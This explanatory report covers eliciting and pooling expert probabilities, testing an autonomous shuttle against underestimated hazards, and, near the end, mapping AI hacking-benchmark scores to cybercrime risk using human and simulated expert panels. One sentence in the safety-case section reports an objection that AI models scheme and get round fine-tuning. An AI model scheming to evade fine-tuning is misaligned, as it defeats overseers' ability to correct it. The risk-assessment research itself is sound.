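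Similar questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If last year's camera had an unusually bad lens, every engineer will err in the same direction on every question about light. Calleo estimates that in three studies with related seed questions, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much evidence as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figures depend on how the analyst models the relationship between questions. The analyst should therefore replace five questions about glare, dusk and headlights with a mixture of questions about light, weather, clothing and obstructions.

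### More complicated methods

Some methods combine expert opinions through much more elaborate calculations. Fuzzy methods replace probabilities with degrees of truth for statements such as "the risk is high". Others use Bayesian networks, neural networks or the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that any of these methods predicts risk better than simple averaging.

Rae and Alexander's best example is a review of Bayesian networks in the study of accidents at sea. It found more than 30 papers that used these networks with expert opinions to estimate risk. Most of the papers suggested that the networks were more objective and reduced bias, but none provided evidence that they were more accurate. Research on the Analytic Hierarchy Process also lacks this evidence, though Rae and Alexander mention a paper that reported managers feeling more confident in the results.

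The methods may still work despite the lack of evidence, and the criticism applies to them only as ways of combining opinions. A team that fills a network with recorded data, like the one for the four lidars, can check it against further recordings. But even when elaborate calculations don't reduce accuracy, they hide the assumptions behind the answer and make it look more reliable than the opinions it's based on. The shuttle's engineers can check an average of three numbers in their heads. If a consultant offers them a fuzzy network instead, they should ask how its past predictions compared with those from a simple average.

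Rae and Alexander also cite a study of online fantasy football in which larger groups made better predictions up to a point, after which additional members added more noise than information. Averaging only the better half of a panel might therefore be a simple way to get much of the benefit of performance weights, provided that the team has past results to identify that half.

### When not to pool

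Suppose two engineers put the probability that low sun is active at 0.05 and two put it at 0.95. The mean is 0.5, the same as if all four had each answered 0.5 because they had no idea. The two cases call for different plans, because engineers who have no idea need a test, while those who confidently disagree may only need to compare their reasons. If one pair believes that the makers trained the software on images with glare and the other believes they didn't, somebody can look through the training images that afternoon. Until somebody has checked, the report to whoever signs off the plan should give both numbers and both reasons.

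If the two pairs assumed different sun angles, an average of their estimates describes neither case, and the facilitator should reword the question and ask again.

When the disagreement is real, the team can check whether it affects the decision. If the cut-off for the first round of simulation is 0.05, estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for low sun all keep it in the plan, so the team doesn't need to combine them. If the team would pay for a week on the track only at a probability above 0.4, the mean of 0.53 is high enough, but one engineer's estimate of 0.2 is not. The person who approves the spending should know that the decision depends on how much weight that estimate gets.

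Seed questions can also show that no one on the panel deserves much trust. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001. The classical model still gave 98 percent of the weight to one of them, because it only compares the experts with each other. If the shuttle's panel did that badly, the team would do better to publish the range of estimates and include low sun in the tests regardless of what the engineers think of it.

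## How biased estimates distort a test programme, and how results correct them

If an engineer overestimates the probability that a factor matters, the team wastes some test runs on it, but the results soon reveal the mistake. An underestimate can last for the whole test programme, because the team tests the factor only lightly and gets few results that could correct the estimate.

Suppose the shuttle's route crosses a square with tram rails. After rain, the rails reflect the sky and car headlights, and the bright streaks break up pedestrians' outlines. The shuttle then fails to detect four pedestrians in 1,000 instead of the usual one, but nobody knows this yet. The experts put the probability that wet rails are active at 0.05, because none of them has seen a camera fail there and the reflections don't bother human drivers.

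The team's simulator doesn't draw the reflections, so the team has to test on a track, where it can afford 600 runs. It divides them among five factors in proportion to the experts' probabilities:

| Factor | Probability that it is active | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 0.50 | 300 |
| Rain | 0.20 | 120 |
| Pale coat | 0.15 | 90 |
| Parked vehicles | 0.10 | 60 |
| Wet tram rails | 0.05 | 30 |

### Thirty clean runs

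With a miss rate of 0.004, the chance of seeing at least one miss in 30 runs is:

1 − 0.996^30 = 0.11

The team therefore has an 89 percent chance of seeing no misses. With 200 runs, it would have a 55 percent chance of seeing at least one. A 95 percent chance would require about 750 runs on the rails alone, more than the team has for the whole programme.

The team can also work out what 30 clean runs exclude. If the shuttle missed 9.5 percent of pedestrians on wet rails, it would still complete 30 runs without a miss one time in 20:

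(1 − 0.095)^30 = 0.05

At the usual 95 percent confidence, the clean runs exclude only miss rates above about 9.5 percent, which is nearly 24 times the true rate. Two hundred clean runs would exclude rates above 1.5 percent. Readers can't tell this from a test report entry that reads "wet rails: passed", so the entry should give the number of runs and the highest miss rate they do not exclude.

### What coverage measures

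After the track tests, the team can truthfully report 100 percent coverage, because it ran every value of every factor in its plan at least once. The 30 runs on wet rails count as much towards that figure as the 300 in low sun. Factors that nobody listed don't reduce it, because coverage is measured against the plan, not against conditions on the street. A manager who reads "100 percent coverage" and "no failures on wet rails" will probably feel more confident, although the tests had little chance of finding the problem.

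Zhao and colleagues explain why even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage records which conditions the testers have tried. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of the failure rate in each one multiplied by its share of real operation. If the rails are wet in a tenth of encounters and the miss rate is 0.001 in the rest, the overall rate is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0013

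Coverage does not provide the rates or the shares. A team that assumed wet rails were harmless would expect the shuttle to miss pedestrians at a rate of 0.001, but the actual rate would be 30 percent higher.

Coverage figures also rely on results carrying over to similar conditions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most test methods assume that an automated driver that passes a hard test would pass easier ones, and that if it completes a manoeuvre from one starting position, it would also complete it from any position along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not behave like this. If the shuttle resembles those autopilots, stopping for a pedestrian 10 metres away is weak evidence that it would stop for one at 15 metres.

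### Correcting an estimate with results

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when results come in. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the results if the factor is active ÷ chance of the results if it is not)

The experts' probability of 0.05 corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Suppose the shuttle, against the odds, misses two pedestrians in the 30 runs on wet rails. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the miss rate is 0.004 if wet rails are active and 0.001 if they aren't. The results are then 14.7 times as likely if the rails are active:

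(0.004/0.001)² × (0.996/0.999)^28 = 14.7

The new odds are 0.053 × 14.7 = 0.77, or a probability of 0.44. If the other estimates stay the same, wet rails move from last place in the plan to second, behind low sun.

The table shows how the same runs would affect people who started with different probabilities.

| Misses in 30 runs | Chance of this result at a miss rate of 0.004 | New probability, starting from 0.05 | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0 |
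|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0.046 | 0.19 | 0 |
| One | 11% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Two | 0.6% | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0 |

By far the most likely result is no misses, which should hardly change anyone's estimate, because 30 clean runs are almost as likely if the rails are active as if they aren't. But the team may well treat the clean runs as confirmation that the experts were right. The low estimate led the team to do so few runs that the results were unlikely to change it.

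If an expert gives a factor a probability of zero, no test result can raise it, because updating multiplies the probability by some number and zero times any number is zero. Leaving a factor off the list has the same effect, which is another reason to include an item for "everything else". Even if experts give that item too little probability, as people did in the experiment with the car that won't start, results can still raise it.

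The rule compares only the possibilities that someone gives it. Even if wet rails were active, with a miss rate of 0.004, two misses in 30 runs would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The true rate may be much higher than anyone considered. Suppose the experts had split their 0.05, giving 0.04 to a miss rate of 0.004 and 0.01 to a rate of 0.05. After two misses, their probability that wet rails are active would be 0.88 instead of 0.44. When the results fit none of the possibilities well, the team should look for another explanation, such as a dirty lens on the day of the tests, before it recalculates.

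### When operation differs from the tests

The track runs give no information about how often the rails are wet in service, and the team may have misjudged that too. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) uses an invented example to show how such a mistake can affect a safety estimate. Five vehicles operate in five kinds of driving conditions. The assessor expects 10 percent of their miles to be in the worst conditions, where she puts the accident rate at 0.0066 per mile. The fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident.

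After 500 miles without an accident, the assessor's estimate of the overall accident rate falls if she treats all miles alike. But 127 of those miles were in the worst conditions, which suggests that such conditions are more common than she thought. Popov's method raises their expected share from 10 to about 23 percent. The estimated accident rate in those conditions falls to 0.0047 per mile, but their larger share outweighs this, so on Popov's figures the expected overall rate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile.

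This reasoning applies only if the miles are typical of future service. If the makers had deliberately sent the vehicles into bad conditions, the mileage wouldn't show how common those conditions are. The shuttle's team should therefore update its estimate of exposure using only ordinary journeys, not track runs.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weight it by how often that situation occurs. If the vehicle can't identify its situation with certainty, their method divides each result among the possible ones. Applied to software that detects people and vehicles in road images, the method revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. For the shuttle, it would reveal a similar gap, since only 30 of the 600 runs were on wet rails.

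Another approach is to compare test data directly with data from operation. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, trained a program to guess which of two sets of road-test recordings a scene came from. If the sets are alike, the program can be right no more than 50 percent of the time. It was right about 53 percent of the time when the recordings came from different weeks in the same region, and 66.5 percent when they came from different regions in the same week. The vehicles used the same version of the driving software within each comparison.

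In the second result, the program found a group of scenes that was 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other. A shuttle that passes its tests in one town may therefore face quite different conditions in the next. The researchers traced the differences between weeks to more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary road changes that made the test vehicles slow down.

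Lu and colleagues then corrected for the differences between weeks by giving more weight to scenes that were more common in the later week. Using one week's recordings, they estimated how often uncomfortable driving would occur in each of two later weeks, and their estimates were within 1 percent of the true figures. Missed pedestrians are much rarer than uncomfortable driving, so the shuttle's team couldn't expect such precision. Reweighting also can't help with a situation that never occurs in the first set of recordings. The program worked from the positions, speeds and sizes of road users and the layout of the road, so it wouldn't detect that one week had more wet rails than another.

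### Finding missing factors in data

If the listed factors don't explain a failure, an unlisted one may be responsible. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, searched for unlisted factors using the Bayesian network for lidar that two experts had helped to build. They estimated the network's probabilities from 80 percent of their recordings, then used it to calculate how improbable the outcome was for each object in the other 20 percent. They flagged any scene in which more than 5 percent of the objects had outcomes as improbable as the rarest 5 percent in the first set.

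On average, the procedure flagged fewer than 4 percent of the scenes, few enough for the experts to examine by eye. In the trial with the most flagged scenes, 62 contained surprising results for missed objects. The experts identified a possible new cause in 33 of them and found nothing unusual in the rest. They mentioned heavy traffic and vehicle dimensions most often, in 20 scenes each. Other possible causes included cars loaded on a trailer, and in eight scenes the problem seemed to be a labelling mistake.

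Adee and colleagues then added some of the candidates to the network and ran the procedure again. If a candidate explained the surprises, adding it should reduce their number. They also tried removing one of the original causes, an object being partly cut off from view.

| Change to the network | Change in the number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density added as a cause of missed objects | −25% | Accepted |
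| Traffic density added as a cause of hidden objects | −50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density added as a cause of reflections | +8% | Rejected |
| Vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) added as a cause of missed objects | +29% | Rejected |
| Type of road (highway or urban) added as a cause of missed objects | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Partial cut-off removed as a cause of missed objects | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

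The experts made the final decision in each case. They didn't accept road type as a factor, although it reduced the number of flagged scenes, because less than half a percent of the data came from urban roads. The rejection of vehicle activity is encouraging because it shows that the procedure can rule out a plausible idea.

The procedure could have found the problem with the tram rails. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect several pedestrians in the square an hour after the rain has stopped. The network has nodes for rain and low sun, but neither is present, so the failures look improbable and the procedure flags the scene. An engineer looking at the picture might notice the rails. However, people can find something unusual in almost any street scene, so the team should mix in some unflagged scenes without telling the engineer which are which. To test her suggestion, somebody would then have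 to label the recordings for wet rails. Adee and colleagues couldn't test several of their experts' suggestions because they had no labels for them.

Data can also show which of the listed factors matter. Neelofar and Aleti (2022), in *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, analysed 28,946 simulated scenarios of the Baidu Apollo driving system, of which 12,930 ended in a collision or an unsafe distance. They described each scenario by 61 features, then narrowed these to ten. They first removed features that duplicated others or had very little correlation with the outcome, then grouped the rest by similarity and searched for the combination of one feature from each group that best predicted the outcome.

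A model using the ten features predicted the outcomes of new scenarios with an F1 score of 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms. Models using randomly chosen features scored 0.78, so the selection helped, but much of the information was available from other features too. In a second set of tests, on lane keeping, the method reduced 15 features to three, and the same kind of model scored 0.77, against 0.68 with random features. This was a harder test because the training and evaluation scenarios came from different generators.

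Some results were not obvious. Hard braking often went with danger when the traffic light was green or there was no light, but not when it was red. Neelofar and Aleti suggest that this is because vehicles behind have already slowed down for a red light but are otherwise moving at full speed. A low initial speed also went with danger, because the vehicle was often pulling out of a parking space into moving traffic, whereas an engineer might well have guessed that a higher speed was worse.

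However, the method would probably have missed the shuttle's trouble with pale coats, because its first step removes features that matter little on their own. The 61 features included weather and light, but none of the ten concerned either. Weather and light may have mattered little to that system, or the simulator's rain and darkness may have disturbed its sensors less than real rain and darkness would. Correlation also can't show which features cause failures. For example, a vehicle may brake hard because it is already in danger.

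Neelofar and Aleti also measured how much of the possible range of the ten features the scenarios covered. Almost 29,000 scenarios covered about a third of it, and the lane-keeping tests covered half the range of their three features. These figures are more informative than the shuttle team's 100 percent because they show where there are gaps. But they still depend on the original list of features, and Neelofar and Aleti acknowledge that extracting features takes considerable knowledge of the field.

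Newer tools generate the scenarios as well. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes one that writes each scenario as structured text and runs it in a simulator. If the vehicle breaches a safety limit, the tool flags the scenario as a previously unknown danger and saves the text so that others can repeat the run. The tool represents the scene as objects on a coordinate grid, not as a detailed picture, so it may find awkward arrangements of obstacles that no engineer would think of, but it is unlikely to find a reflection that confuses a camera.

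All these methods save experts from searching through thousands of scenes or scenarios, but experts still have to choose what to record, recognise the rails in a flagged picture, and decide whether a pattern is a cause or a coincidence. The methods also need failures to analyse, so they can't be used on the shuttle's 30 runs on wet rails if it completes them all without a miss.

### Tests that people expect to pass

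Testers can miss a factor's effect even with plenty of runs if they choose easy ones. The calculations for the tram rails assumed that the runs were typical of encounters on wet rails. But a tester who believes the rails are harmless may have a pedestrian in a dark coat walk briskly across them at noon. A harder test would have someone in pale trousers standing between them at dusk.

Research on software testing suggests that this is a real danger. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023), testers designed test cases in an experiment in Oulu and three replications. They significantly favoured tests that were consistent with the program's specification over inconsistent ones. If a form accepts ages from 18 to 65, for example, a consistent test enters 30 and an inconsistent one enters −5. Time pressure strengthened this preference across the four experiments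 combined. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review, links this kind of bias in testing to more defects in the finished product.

Vehicle testers may differ from software testers, particularly if their job is to find dangerous situations. *What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, based on interviews with 12 software testers, reports that experience makes testers more inclined to challenge their expectations. It also reports that time pressure makes them less inclined to do so, which agrees with the experiments. The final weeks before a launch are therefore a bad time to decide how to test a factor that everyone expects to be harmless.

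*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes confirmation bias, in which people protect a belief they already hold, from the "positive test strategy", in which they test a new idea by examining cases where they expect it to hold. The team can use this habit to find hazards by asking a tester to check that "wet rails hide pedestrians" rather than that "wet rails are harmless", because the tester will tend to look for cases in which the given statement is true.

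The review also describes an experiment on a closely related bias. In the control group, 50 percent of people showed the bias, compared with 27.5 percent of those who were instructed to look for evidence both for and against a claim. So for each factor, the team could ask the tester to write down the run that the shuttle is most likely to fail, and include it in the plan.

### A checking routine

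The team can build several checks into the programme without knowing which of its estimates are wrong. The first is to set aside some runs that ignore the experts' ranking and follow the mix of conditions in real service. Zhao and colleagues show that neither chosen scenarios nor random driving is always better at finding faults, and the tram rails illustrate why. If the rails are wet in 10 percent of encounters, 600 random runs would include about 60 on wet rails and have a 21 percent chance of producing a miss there. The experts' plan includes 30 runs on wet rails and has an 11 percent chance. If the rails are wet in only 1 percent of encounters, the chance for the random runs falls to 2 percent, and the experts' plan is better.

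Random runs on a track are expensive, but the team can get similar data by running the software while a human drives the shuttle. In 20,000 encounters, about 2,000 would be on wet rails, and the software would miss about eight pedestrians there instead of the two expected at its usual rate. Somebody would have to review the recordings to find the misses, which is a lot of work, but the review would also reveal misses caused by factors that nobody listed.

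Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, likewise combine tests of known scenarios with runs in realistic simulated traffic. Dangerous events are rare, so the simulation includes more of them, and each is given less weight in the results to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. They cite a study in which over 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but unusual conditions could still raise the risk. If they made up 5 percent of driving and 10 percent of crashes, the crash rate in those conditions would be roughly double the rate in other driving.

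Changing each estimate shows how sensitive the plan is to it. If the experts' probability for wet rails rises from 0.05 to 0.20, wet rails get 104 runs instead of 30, and the chance of seeing at least one miss, at a miss rate of 0.004 per run, rises from 11 to 34 percent. Raising the probability for low sun by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.65, increases its runs from 300 to 339 and the chance of seeing a miss at that rate only from 70 to 74 percent. The plan therefore depends much more on the accuracy of the low estimates. Specialists disagreed so widely about the hazards of a driverless pod that an error of 0.15 is quite possible.

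This suggests that the team shouldn't divide its runs strictly in proportion to the probabilities. Giving every factor a minimum, perhaps 100 runs, would protect against estimates that are too low. The 120 extra runs could come from low sun, where the remaining 180 would still have a 51 percent chance of producing a miss at that rate.

The team also needs a log that compares each estimate with the outcome. Such logs tend to be incomplete, because the team thoroughly tests the factors that experts consider important and seldom learns whether the others matter. To fill this gap, the team can pick a few factors with low estimates at random and test them properly. Suppose it picks five factors that the experts each gave a probability of 0.05, and two turn out to be active. If the estimates were well calibrated, the chance of finding two or more would be only about 2 percent, so the team would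 have good reason to raise its other low estimates.

The log should record what kind of failure occurred, since missing a pedestrian is very different from braking for a reflection. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that without this detail, even an assessor who tries to interpret the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper's example also records the software version and the driving conditions, because its calculations assume that both stay the same. Some entries require judgement. If the shuttle brakes, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't, so someone has to reconstruct it from the recording made before it braked.

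Finally, people with no stake in the release should review the plan before the tests and the results afterwards. The interviews with the 12 testers suggest that reviews by other members of the project can help, but those colleagues usually work to the same launch date. Liu and colleagues propose that a third party assess the vehicle as a closed box, without needing to know how it works inside.

Outsiders usually know less than the experts about the cameras and software, so they should see the experts' reasons as well as their numbers and be free to question both. They should also control some of the runs, because a reviewer who can only comment on a plan has little influence once the track booking has started. With 60 runs of their own, they could triple the number of runs on wet rails, which would raise the chance of seeing a miss in those conditions from 11 to 30 percent.

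## Judging what an AI benchmark says about real harm

Engineers can test their estimate for wet tram rails by driving the shuttle across some. People who assess frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, can seldom test their estimates so directly. They can give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and learn that it solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises. But a developer or a government needs to know how much more likely a damaging attack has become, and nobody can test that by giving the model to criminals and counting the attacks. Experts have to use their judgement to estimate that probability from the score. This is the same relevance question as before, except that experts now judge how much a model's capability affects the chance of a successful crime, rather than how much low sun affects the chance that the shuttle misses a pedestrian in its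 path.

### From a hacking exercise to a crime

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested this on one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends tailored phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts judged only the malware step, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to a language model. The scenario set the step's chance of success without a model at 25 percent, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

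The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Each exercise's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues picked five exercises, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve. The workshop went through the IDEA protocol quickly, with seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

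Nine of the 20 people invited came. Two left after an hour, and the researchers excluded two others who had misread the question, so the estimates for the three hardest exercises come from five people. The panel worked in two groups, and neither heard the other's discussion. The table gives everyone's final estimates.

| Fastest human time for the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Mean |
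|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 28, 28, 29% | 25.5, 25.5, 30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35, 41, 45, 45% | 27, 28, 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32, 40, 45% | 30, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55, 60, 60% | 33, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75% | 38, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25 percent to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve nearly the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. For the hardest exercise, the mean of 58 percent seems a poor summary, because no individual estimate in the table was near it. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that an exercise is a tidy, isolated puzzle, while real malware has to cope with many connected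 problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well.

The split may reflect the discussion in each group as well as who was in it. The organisers had spread colleagues from the same organisation across both groups, so there was no obvious reason for the groups to differ. One member of Group A moved from 40 to 55 percent on the four-hour exercise after a discussion with colleagues who had said 55 and 60. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard an exercise was to how closely it resembled a real network. With only five people left, assigning them to groups differently might have produced a different gap. Having the groups exchange reasons before the final estimates would have been an easy precaution.

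The experts also noted that the question didn't specify how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had, or how good the average group was at using language models. It was also unclear whether the model could solve the exercise every time or had managed it once after several attempts. Some exercises seemed to have taken the human teams a long time because they were tedious rather than difficult, which may be why the two-hour exercise scored no higher than the 42-minute one. Because the exercises came in order of difficulty, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

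### From one step to a year's damage

The malware step is only part of the attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method for modelling the whole attack. The last step produces a probability distribution for the harm done in a year.

The analysts first choose scenarios. In the paper's cyber example, they combine lists of possible attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 combinations, then keep a few that are plausible and mostly have precedents. This selection is likely to miss an entirely new kind of attack, much as the shuttle's tests miss an unlisted factor. The researchers accept this for a forecast of the next 12 months.

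Next they divide each scenario into parts that an expert can judge: how many groups attempt the attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely each stage is to succeed if the earlier ones did, and how much damage a successful attack causes. Smaller parts are easier to judge, but dividing a scenario more finely can leave out routes that an expert would have included in an overall estimate.

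The third step is to estimate each part as it would be without AI, using incident reports and historical rates. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was only one expert, and catching the planted errors doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

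The fourth step matches each part with a benchmark, preferably one on which the best models still score well below the maximum. In the fifth step, experts use the IDEA protocol to give an estimate and a range for each part at about five levels of capability. The question now specifies that the model solves the named exercise more than 90% of the time and mostly fails at harder ones, which removes one ambiguity found in the pilot. A single scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

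The last step combines the answers by simulation. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI 50 groups each make four attempts a year, that the three stages succeed with probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5, and that each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is:

50 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × $2 million = $10 million

The middle probability is for the malware stage. If a model raised it to 0.38, as Group B thought the most capable model would, the expected damage would be about $15 million. At Group A's average of 0.72, it would be about $29 million. In each of thousands of runs, the simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them, so the two groups' estimates aren't merged into one figure. If half the experts agreed with each group and their ranges were narrow, the results would form two clusters, with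 few near the average of $22 million. The analyst can then see that the probability of damage exceeding $20 million is about one half, and that whether it does depends on which group is right.

Some of the simplifications probably make the risk look smaller than it is. The simulation draws each expert's values for the parts separately, although an AI model that makes attacks easier will probably also attract more attackers. Suppose an expert thinks AI will lead, with equal probability, to either 50 groups with a 0.25 chance of success each or 150 groups with a 0.45 chance each. If each group tries once, the expected number of successes is 40. Drawing the two values separately gives 100 × 0.35 = 35, because half the draws combine many groups with a low chance or few groups with a high one. The method also uses the noisy-OR formula without its background term, so it treats any route to success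 that nobody listed as impossible. Murray and colleagues add that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so rare and very damaging attacks need a separate model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios and estimated that the AI systems of the time increased risk in seven of them. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study of one scenario, a ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark exercises got harder. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, which seems reasonable given the uncertainty.

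### Language models in place of experts

Nine experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, and few people know both AI and computer crime. To cover more scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted language models to answer as experts and had one human specialist check for implausible values.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already run a Delphi procedure with a panel made up entirely of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies were assigned 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The procedure stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

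The researchers validated the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The site had posted them after the end of the model's training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters, and better calibrated, even though the humans could use news from the months after the model's training ended. But good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. The questions were also about general world events, and forecasting those is a different task from judging whether a company would switch off a profitable system.

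The way the procedure combines answers is also open to question, because it gives the most weight to the copies whose answers changed least from round to round. A copy that outputs 60 percent five times gets a large weight even if 60 percent is wrong. Cooke's model instead weights experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers.

Barrett and colleagues then had the panel judge eight possible objections to an argument that an AI system was safe. It gave a probability of 71 percent to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19 percent to the objection that models scheme and get round fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points. That figure measures how reproducible the estimates are, but more runs would repeat any mistake in the model's training data. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting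 chosen by the researchers that controls how random the answers are.

The December 2025 method uses five simulated cybersecurity specialists, and Murray and colleagues report four checks on them:

- From descriptions of Cybench exercises, the simulated experts could pick up which ones had taken human teams longer.
- Their estimates of the help criminals would get rose with the difficulty of the exercise.
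- The estimates moved in the right direction when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defences.
- The trend and the reasons resembled those of one of two groups of human experts.

Only the first check compares answers with known facts, and those facts are about exercises rather than crimes. Simulated experts who said that three exercises of rising difficulty would add 1, 2 and 3 points to the criminals' chances would pass the second and third checks as easily as ones who said 10, 20 and 30. The fourth check is weaker than it sounds because, if the human groups differed as much as those in the pilot did, a simulated panel could pass by matching either of two widely different sets of answers.

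In a harder test, reported in *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a simulated panel predict it from the other agents' scores and some descriptions. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the average error on three benchmarks was between 4.5 and 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the mean of the other scores was used as the prediction. Most of the panels' advantage came from the agents' names, which the models evidently already associated with strong or weak performance. The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty, and the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

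This is evidence of accuracy about capability only. The experts in the pilot knew what the model could do because it was stated in the question. They disagreed about what criminals would achieve with it, and a benchmark score cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What agreement with human experts shows

Lorenz and Fritz also put the pilot's questions to panels simulated by language models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The models' training had ended before the pilot came out, so the pilot's answers weren't in their training data.

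Human experts and models that agree may still have drawn on the same sources. If most published accounts of malware came from security companies, which write about the attacks that worked, experts who had read those accounts and models trained on them would both overestimate how often attacks succeed, and their estimates would agree closely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two methods can't rule out that both are wrong. Agreement is still worth checking because it rules out some problems, such as a garbled prompt or a model that ignores the question, but it does little to reveal errors that a whole profession shares.

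A panel of five simulated experts is also not much like a panel of five people. On the ransomware questions, answers from the same model playing different roles differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round, while answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8. After the panel had seen a summary of its answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models hardly changed, at 4.4. It would therefore be a mistake to take the narrow final spread between roles as a sign of certainty. Changing the model is a better test, and it can reverse a conclusion. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts gave lower estimates of additional risk than the humans did, but in the later study Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans of how many attackers and attempts AI would add in the scenarios with more capable models.

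In one case, disagreement helped expose an ambiguous question. Both simulated panels estimated the size of a ransom at less than the starting value that assumed no AI. Their written reasons showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied two figures from the briefing, a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, to get $165,000. Once the researchers reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. A human panel might have misread the briefing in the same way, and reconvening it would have taken weeks. However, the disagreement gave the researchers a reason to look for an ambiguity, and they would probably have missed an equally ambiguous question that happened to produce matching answers.

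Reproducible estimates are useful even when their accuracy is unknown. An analyst can remove a piece of evidence to see whether the estimate changes, or redo the estimate when new evidence arrives, though neither makes the original estimate correct.

### Seven claims at 99.3 percent

A developer deciding whether to release a model may put its evidence into a safety case, and someone then has to judge how confident to be in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues worked through a small part of a safety case. Its main claim is that the developer would take its system offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack. Three claims support it: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will revise the safety case within the next five, and the company will switch the system off within one more day. Each of these depends on a further claim that the evidence offered for it is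 relevant. A seventh supporting claim is that the first three together are enough to establish the main claim.

If the claims are independent and all of them have to be true, their probabilities multiply. With the researchers' illustrative values, the result is:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17

Most of those values would sound respectable one at a time. To reach 95 percent overall with seven equal values, each has to be:

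0.95^(1/7) = 0.993

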